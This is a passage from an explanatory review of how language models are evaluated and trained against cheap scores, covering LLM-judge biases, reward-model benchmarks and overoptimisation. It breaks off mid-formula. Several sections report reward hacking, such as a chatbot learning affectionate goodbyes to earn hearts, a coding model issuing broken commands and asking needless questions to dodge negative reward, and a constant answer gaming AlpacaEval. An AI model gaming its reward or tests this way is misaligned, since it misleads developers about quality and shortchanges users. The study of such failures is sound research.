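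Fine-tuning does not always make a comparison of base models more informative. Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, fine-tuned 27 tiny models (16 million parameters each) on a set of language tasks. The models' perplexities ranged from 89 to 384, but their final scores all fell between 50.0 and 53.1. Models with random parameters and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning. At this size, pretraining made almost no difference to the final scores, so the tasks could not show which model had the best pretraining.

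Preparing every model equally also takes more compute than an ordinary test, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. On two mathematics benchmarks, this also made the rankings of models more similar.

Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity can be a good guide to fine-tuned results. For base models, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.77 with task rankings afterwards, which means that about 88% of pairs were in the right order. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, the correlation was 0.50. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that perplexity is no longer a useful guide after post-training.

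The comparisons behind the 88% were easier than those behind the 33% to 38% in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a much larger model usually has both a lower perplexity and better results. Zeng and colleagues compared models of one size, where differences in objective and learning rate could outweigh differences in quality. A developer choosing between base models of the same size faces the harder kind of comparison, and would learn more from giving each finalist a small, identical amount of the planned post-training than from comparing their perplexities.

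## Can automatic grading of answers stand in for human preference?

Automatic grading can usually distinguish a strong assistant from a weak one, and on many tasks an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Automatic grading is much less reliable for choosing between two similar candidates, because the difference between them may affect the grade less than an answer's length, its formatting, or the judge's bias towards models from its own developer.

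### How an instruction-following score is made

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, shows the basic method. The model under test and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer a fixed set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts would give 60%. The reference model scores 50% against itself.

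*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which needs no reference model. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers out of ten.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model rated the prompts on qualities such as complexity and specificity, and the researchers kept 500 of the most demanding. The judge compares each answer from the model being tested with one from an early version of GPT-4, and does so twice, swapping the order of the two answers.

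Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on the same 20 models, using the arena ranking as the target:

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with the arena | Pairs of models it separates with confidence | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 23% | $10 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.92 | 83% | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 87% | $20 |

A benchmark separates two models with confidence if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores do not overlap. The researchers obtained the better-known figure for Arena-Hard, a correlation of 0.986, after removing the estimated effects of style from both the benchmark and the arena votes.

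These early versions are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still common. Arena-Hard 2.0, for example, has 500 difficult questions, many of them technical, and 250 creative writing tasks. Developers also give judges a rubric, a list of criteria to check. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), rubric grading is now used in health care, with expert-written criteria.

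Some researchers combine judges with tests that software can check. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), Arena-Hard's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.91 with the arena ranking. Averaging Arena-Hard's ranking with one from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, raised the correlation to 0.95.

### Choosing between two close candidates

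The three benchmarks in the table correlate almost equally with the arena, yet MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. This is the problem of restricted range. Much of the correlation comes from easy pairs, such as GPT-4 and a small open model. The choice of models may also help explain why length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 in Dubois and colleagues' set of 38 models but 0.92 among these 20.

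*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic grading matched human preference less well when the models were close in quality. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, the Kendall correlation with the arena fell by about 0.25 when the researchers kept only pairs of models within about 40 arena points of each other (a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of votes). That fall means the share of pairs the judge put in the wrong order rose by about 12.5 percentage points. Noise in the votes is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers had left out pairs whose arena ratings were too close to separate.

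Results from newer models are no better. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran Arena-Hard 2.0 on 22 models, using each in turn as the reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall correlation with the arena was 0.48, meaning that about 74% of pairs were in the same order as in the arena. The correlation was much higher, at 0.90, with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models. Most of the disagreement with the arena therefore seems to come from differences between the judge and the voters, which comparing more answers with the same judge would not remove. Some of it may arise because the prompts people bring to the arena differ from those in the benchmark.

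The correlation with the arena also depended on the reference model, ranging from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were of little use for ranking the others. A middling model makes a better reference because it wins some comparisons and loses others.

Even with a suitable reference, a benchmark may have too few prompts to reliably detect a small difference between two candidates. Suppose one candidate does better against the reference on 55% of the prompts where their results differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the candidates' results typically differ on only 54% of prompts, the team needs about 1,140 prompts in total, but the benchmark has 750.

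First place in the human ranking can also depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model led Chatbot Arena. In a similar ranking from an LLM judge, changing the leader required removing nine of 49,938 judgments. So when a judge and the arena put different models first, those models may be nearly tied.

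An automatic judge's errors can matter more when they consistently favor one candidate than when they are frequent but random, because adding prompts does not remove the bias. Suppose that people prefer candidate A's answer on 54% of prompts and candidate B's on the rest. One judge makes random mistakes on 30% of prompts, so it gives A a win rate of 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 0.3 = 51.6%. Given several thousand prompts, it will probably pick the right candidate. Another judge is always right when B is better but wrong 15% of the time when A is better. It agrees with people on 92% of prompts, but it gives A a win rate of 0.54 × 0.85 = 45.9% and picks B.

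This may be why a judge that is accurate on single answers is not always good at ranking models. Gao and colleagues ranked judges in two ways, by how often they matched people's individual choices and by how well they reproduced people's ranking of models. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even when both used the same human judgments.

### Length and the regression that corrects for it

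The best-known bias of automatic judges is towards long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. A developer could therefore gain about 14 points over the 50% expected from an even match by adding one sentence to the prompt.

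To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(tested model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψ·γ)

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), θ is the tested model's general advantage over the reference, and d is the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing d by its standard deviation s puts it on a common scale. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has less and less effect. The constant φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the reference model, where γ is the prompt's difficulty and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for the tested model.

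The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the formula predicts when d is zero. Suppose θ and the prompt term add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term it is 40%, so the model's apparent lead comes entirely from its longer answer.

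The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking for short or long answers:

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to detailed answers | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

It also changed the leaderboard. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell. The correlation with the arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models that improvement could be due to chance.

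Length control doesn't fully remove the effect of length, as Claude 2.1's results show. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise found that a model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a very short answer can leave out useful information. The correction can't separate a judge's preference for extra information from a preference for length itself.

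Length bias now varies widely between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini Pro and Llama were among the judges that favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but it used only one set of instructions and one measure of the bias. A team can't assume its own judge is neutral, or that a correction fitted for one judge will suit another.

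A benchmark with little length bias can still be gamed. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

### Order and formatting

Early language-model judges often changed their verdict when the same two answers swapped order. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers from one model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude v1 only 24% of the time.

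Some newer open models do no better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. A judge that picked at random would reverse about 50%, so these judges must often have been choosing an answer by its position.

The order of the answers affects the newest judges much less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), swapping the answers changed 21 and 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for two judges from 2024, but one to six for five judges from 2026. Other biases remained. Averaged over twelve tests, irrelevant changes altered about 9.7 verdicts per 100 for the typical 2026 judge and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

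Teams can cancel any remaining position bias by judging each pair of answers in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they usually count the pair as a tie. This treats both models equally but discards any information in the verdicts about which answer was better, so an evaluation that uses a judge with a strong position bias needs many more prompts.

Style also affects scores. Li and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on Arena-Hard with different style instructions. It scored 44.5 normally and 37.5 when told not to use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Asking for more detail raised its score to 53.5.

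They then added length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model that turns verdicts into scores. After this correction, the normal version scored 41.7 and the detailed version 39.8, so asking for detail no longer helped. But the version told to use Markdown fell from 44.9 to 34.9, five points below the version without it. The instruction may have made the answers worse, or the correction may have been too large. A team that uses style control should therefore look at the raw scores too.

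### Favour for the judge's own family

A judge that ranks its own model first may be biased, or its model may really be the best. To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had several judges rank the same answers. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias for an answer was

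bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 1.2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

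The bias extends to other models from the same family. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge grade its own answers, but judges still gave models from their own family a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than judges from other families gave them. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.1 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7.

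They also showed that a careless measurement of bias can mislead. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When they compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because that text is more predictable to them. They assigned it higher probabilities, and accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This does not prove that predictability causes the bias, but if it does, a model trained on a judge's writing could also gain an unfair advantage.

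The bias matters more when a developer compares its model with a competitor's than when it compares two similar versions of its own, because both versions probably benefit from it. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 70B was the only judge, it ranked itself first and a later version of itself second.

Combining judges from different developers can bring automatic grading closer to human preference. On Arena-Hard, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.97 with both together.

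### When judges agree with people, and with which people

The best defence of LLM judges is that people also disagree with each other, so no judge can match everyone's choices. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert on 85% of first answers, excluding ties, while two experts agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes by ordinary visitors to Chatbot Arena, again excluding ties.

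More recent studies often find that model judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. Several use Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human graders was 0.80, and 27 of 54 model judges reached a similar level. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges and experts had a kappa of 0.82 on whether a proposed law was valid. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

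On more open-ended work, judges can also agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. *InsightPro* (2026) asked three experts to score 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That study had only ten pairs of reports, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. When experts agree so little about what is good, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

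Automatic judges tend to agree less with people on subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used the same judges, people and answers with three different rubrics. For answer quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of people's agreement with each other. For the two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement with an expert on legal explanations, although it tested just 30 documents.

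These comparisons can overstate how well a judge agrees with people. Some studies compare a judge with the average of several people's scores but compare the people with each other one at a time. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so the judge's scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. In the study with three rubrics, the correlation on answer quality was 0.42 between a judge and one person, and 0.47 between two people. Comparing the judge with the average of three people would raise its correlation to about 0.52, and it would then seem to agree with people better than another person does.

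Judges used to do poorly when one answer was correct and the other only looked convincing. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which consists of such pairs, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, but an average of 0.47 for three OpenAI models.

How well an automatic judge agrees with people can depend more on which people are chosen than on which judge is used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries rated by both three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores from one judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Switching to this judge from one 64 times smaller raised the correlation with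 experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but made no real difference to the correlation with crowdworkers.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article the summary was about, and hardly at all on which system had written it. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as poorly as the judge did. The experts and crowdworkers also followed different procedures, so the study can't show why they disagreed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found that two newer judges agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers about summaries, except on fluency.

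GPT-4 predicted chatbot users' votes fairly well, and crowdworkers paid to rate summaries may not resemble those users. Still, a developer that wants to please ordinary users can't rely on an automatic judge's agreement with experts.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better assistant?

Reward models are also automatic graders, and developers use benchmarks to choose between them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it succeeds if it gives the good answer the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time on these prompts.

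In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one, without further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each prompt from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The benchmark and best-of-N sampling are very similar tasks, since both involve finding the best answer in a fixed set.

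The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse assistants, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones.

Some high-scoring reward models produced poor assistants when they were built from a different starting model than the language model, or trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to the developer's own model instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score.

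Predicting results is harder still when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with that after PPO training. For two other personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

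## What happens when a model is trained to raise the cheap score?

The model usually gets better at first, but if training goes on long enough, its real quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Training the model to raise the score makes the score a target, so this is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

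Training a model to raise a score is riskier than using the score to choose among finished models. A developer who picks one of 25 models can do no worse than the worst of them, and nobody built them to exploit the test. The main danger in choosing is the winner's curse, in which the top model's score overstates its quality. Training applies the score thousands of times, and each step moves the model towards whatever scores higher. The model can end up writing answers unlike any that existed when the developer checked the score against the target.

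### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take many human judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

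They did this in two ways, by best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers the proxy chooses from, and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(p_new/p_old) over the new answers, where the two p's are the probabilities of an answer after and before optimisation. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

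KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling gives this curve:

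| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). In this example the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers. Sampling 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many, gives roughly the same gold score as sampling four. The proxy's score never falls as the sample grows, because adding answers to a sample cannot lower its maximum.

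For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence, d², is about 20. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is much stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards. But the formula describes averages, and single questions can behave differently. For example, one model was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Among 100, it was a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000,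 it was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than guessing. Subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

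### The same curve with other methods

No people took part in this experiment, and the gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family. Later researchers repeatedly found the same rise and fall with other models and methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences, and selection among sampled answers.

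Direct training on preferences can also make a model worse if it goes too far, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. In Direct Preference Optimization, the best-known method, the language model trains on pairs of better and worse answers and learns to make the better ones relatively more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

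Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic curve in d did about as well. In the 2022 experiment, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, but in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. Training statistics did not help detect overoptimisation, since among models of the same size, how accurately a model told the better answer from the worse one had no visible relation to its win rate.

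LLM judges with rubrics can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the model on a separate medical benchmark, once with the training judge and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak.

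A judge that was only too lenient would raise all the scores by a similar amount, which could not make the two curves move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues think the cause is that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model can satisfy all of them with one habit. To counter this, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. This reduced the fall on the science questions to 18.0 and 16.4 points, respectively.

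Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address a question that the 2022 formulas leave open, which is how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where gold scores follow a normal distribution, they prove that

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest.

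If p is 1%, for example, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.9 standard deviations, and training past a KL divergence of 4.1 can't raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 8.7. More data therefore lets a developer train further, but a hundred times as much raises the limit by less than 50%.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. With the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm and the plain logarithm fit the data almost equally well (explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation), but the data ruled out growth in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model against the proxy, so the rule still needs to be tested in real training.

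### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's chatbot team saw overoptimisation with real users. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch, and each of the other eight went through a seven-day A/B test. The team reports that seven of the eight raised engagement. Seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both.

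The table compares these live results with the reward model's estimate of each new version's win rate over the old one. User traffic consists of prompts from the public, and internal traffic comes from staff and contractors.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
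| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst live result for depth. The loss may have been small (95% confidence interval: −5.6% to −0.2%), but the large improvement that the reward model predicted did not occur. Win rates on user traffic ranked the other seven versions in nearly the same order as their changes in breadth, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Including version 12 lowers the correlation to 0.45. The comparison is rough because the versions also differed in other ways. For example, version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%.

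As a safeguard, the team also used a second kind of reward model, which compares both answers directly instead of scoring each separately. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, so it also failed to detect the problem. The team built both kinds from the same preference data, so the two probably shared many errors.

After version 12, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for this ceiling is thin. It comes from one failure, and the two versions with the largest gains in breadth, 11 and 14, were both above 65% on user traffic. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14.

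The difference between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. The team now monitors it too, though again only one failure supports it.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 chose the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch of recorded conversations, but in only 57.2% of pairs from October's. On live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Adding October's data to the training set raised accuracy on the October batches to 72.1% for recorded conversations and 64.4% for live chats.

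This is a good reason to collect new preferences as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·ln k to the gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round but did not test this. Fresh prompts also helped in Meta's case. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on older prompts.

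Correcting the reward model does not always stop an unwanted habit from growing. In one experiment, Meta's team removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. According to the team, the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the prompts needed correcting as well.

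### Training on users' heart reactions

Annotators may not share ordinary users' tastes, so developers may want to train on users' own reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for the Meta AI assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users could give a reply a heart, or "love" reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a love reaction.

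There was reason to think hearts mattered, because users who marked a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies with hearts on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like the assistant may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

The predictor worked very well as a test. Han and colleagues used it to score the answers that ten earlier versions of the assistant gave to 10,000 fixed prompts. None of these versions had been trained to earn love reactions. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live A/B tests. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the predictor, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

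Then they trained on it. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted love. Each answered at least a million prompts from live users:

| | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted love | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in love reactions, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
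| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions went up, but the helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The model became more cheerful and more likely to try to end the conversation. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and with the higher weight it sometimes said an affectionate goodbye turn after turn. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

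The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation that went well. Adding farewells doesn't make a conversation better, even though a farewell is a sign of a good one. Reply length, which many teams would check first, changed by no more than 2%.

The predictor still predicted love reactions. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error of the live increases. But love reactions became a weaker sign that the assistant was useful. In a live test that counted only love reactions, the more aggressive version would have looked like a clear success. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of that version came back more often.

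Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with predictors of thumbs-up reactions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to final answers than to clarifying questions, and often at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. OpenAI had a related problem with thumbs-up rewards in GPT-4o. Partly because of version 12, Meta's chatbot team stopped using such predictors as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but kept two of them to help choose answers for fine-tuning.

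Programming tools give a model different loopholes. Cursor turns its users' interactions into rewards for its Composer model and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. A daily.dev summary of Cursor's account reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to issue broken commands, which avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, which the reward also favoured. Meta's reward had the opposite effect and led its model to ask too few questions.

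### Why a proxy can be valid until it becomes the objective

A correlation of 0.95 shows that a proxy works for the differences found among existing models. It doesn't show what happens if training creates a new difference. Suppose that a proxy and its target depend on an assistant's quality q and on a habit b, such as signing off too often:

proxy = q + 2b

target = q − b

Suppose that among existing models q has a standard deviation of 1, b has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The proxy and the target then correlate at 0.96, because the models hardly differ in b. If training raises b by 1 and leaves q alone, the proxy rises by 2 and the target falls by 1. Testing the proxy on more models of the same kind would not have revealed this.

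Noise alone would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, choosing a higher proxy score always gives a higher expected gold score, though the gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score, as in the winner's curse. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

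*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective for the behaviour of some starting system. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse than it was under that system. In a traffic simulation, the true objective was to reduce total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

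It would be nearly impossible to build a proxy that could never fail in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, if a system can behave in any possible way, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant, and so useless as a guide.

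Developers can instead limit how far training moves the model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

target gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

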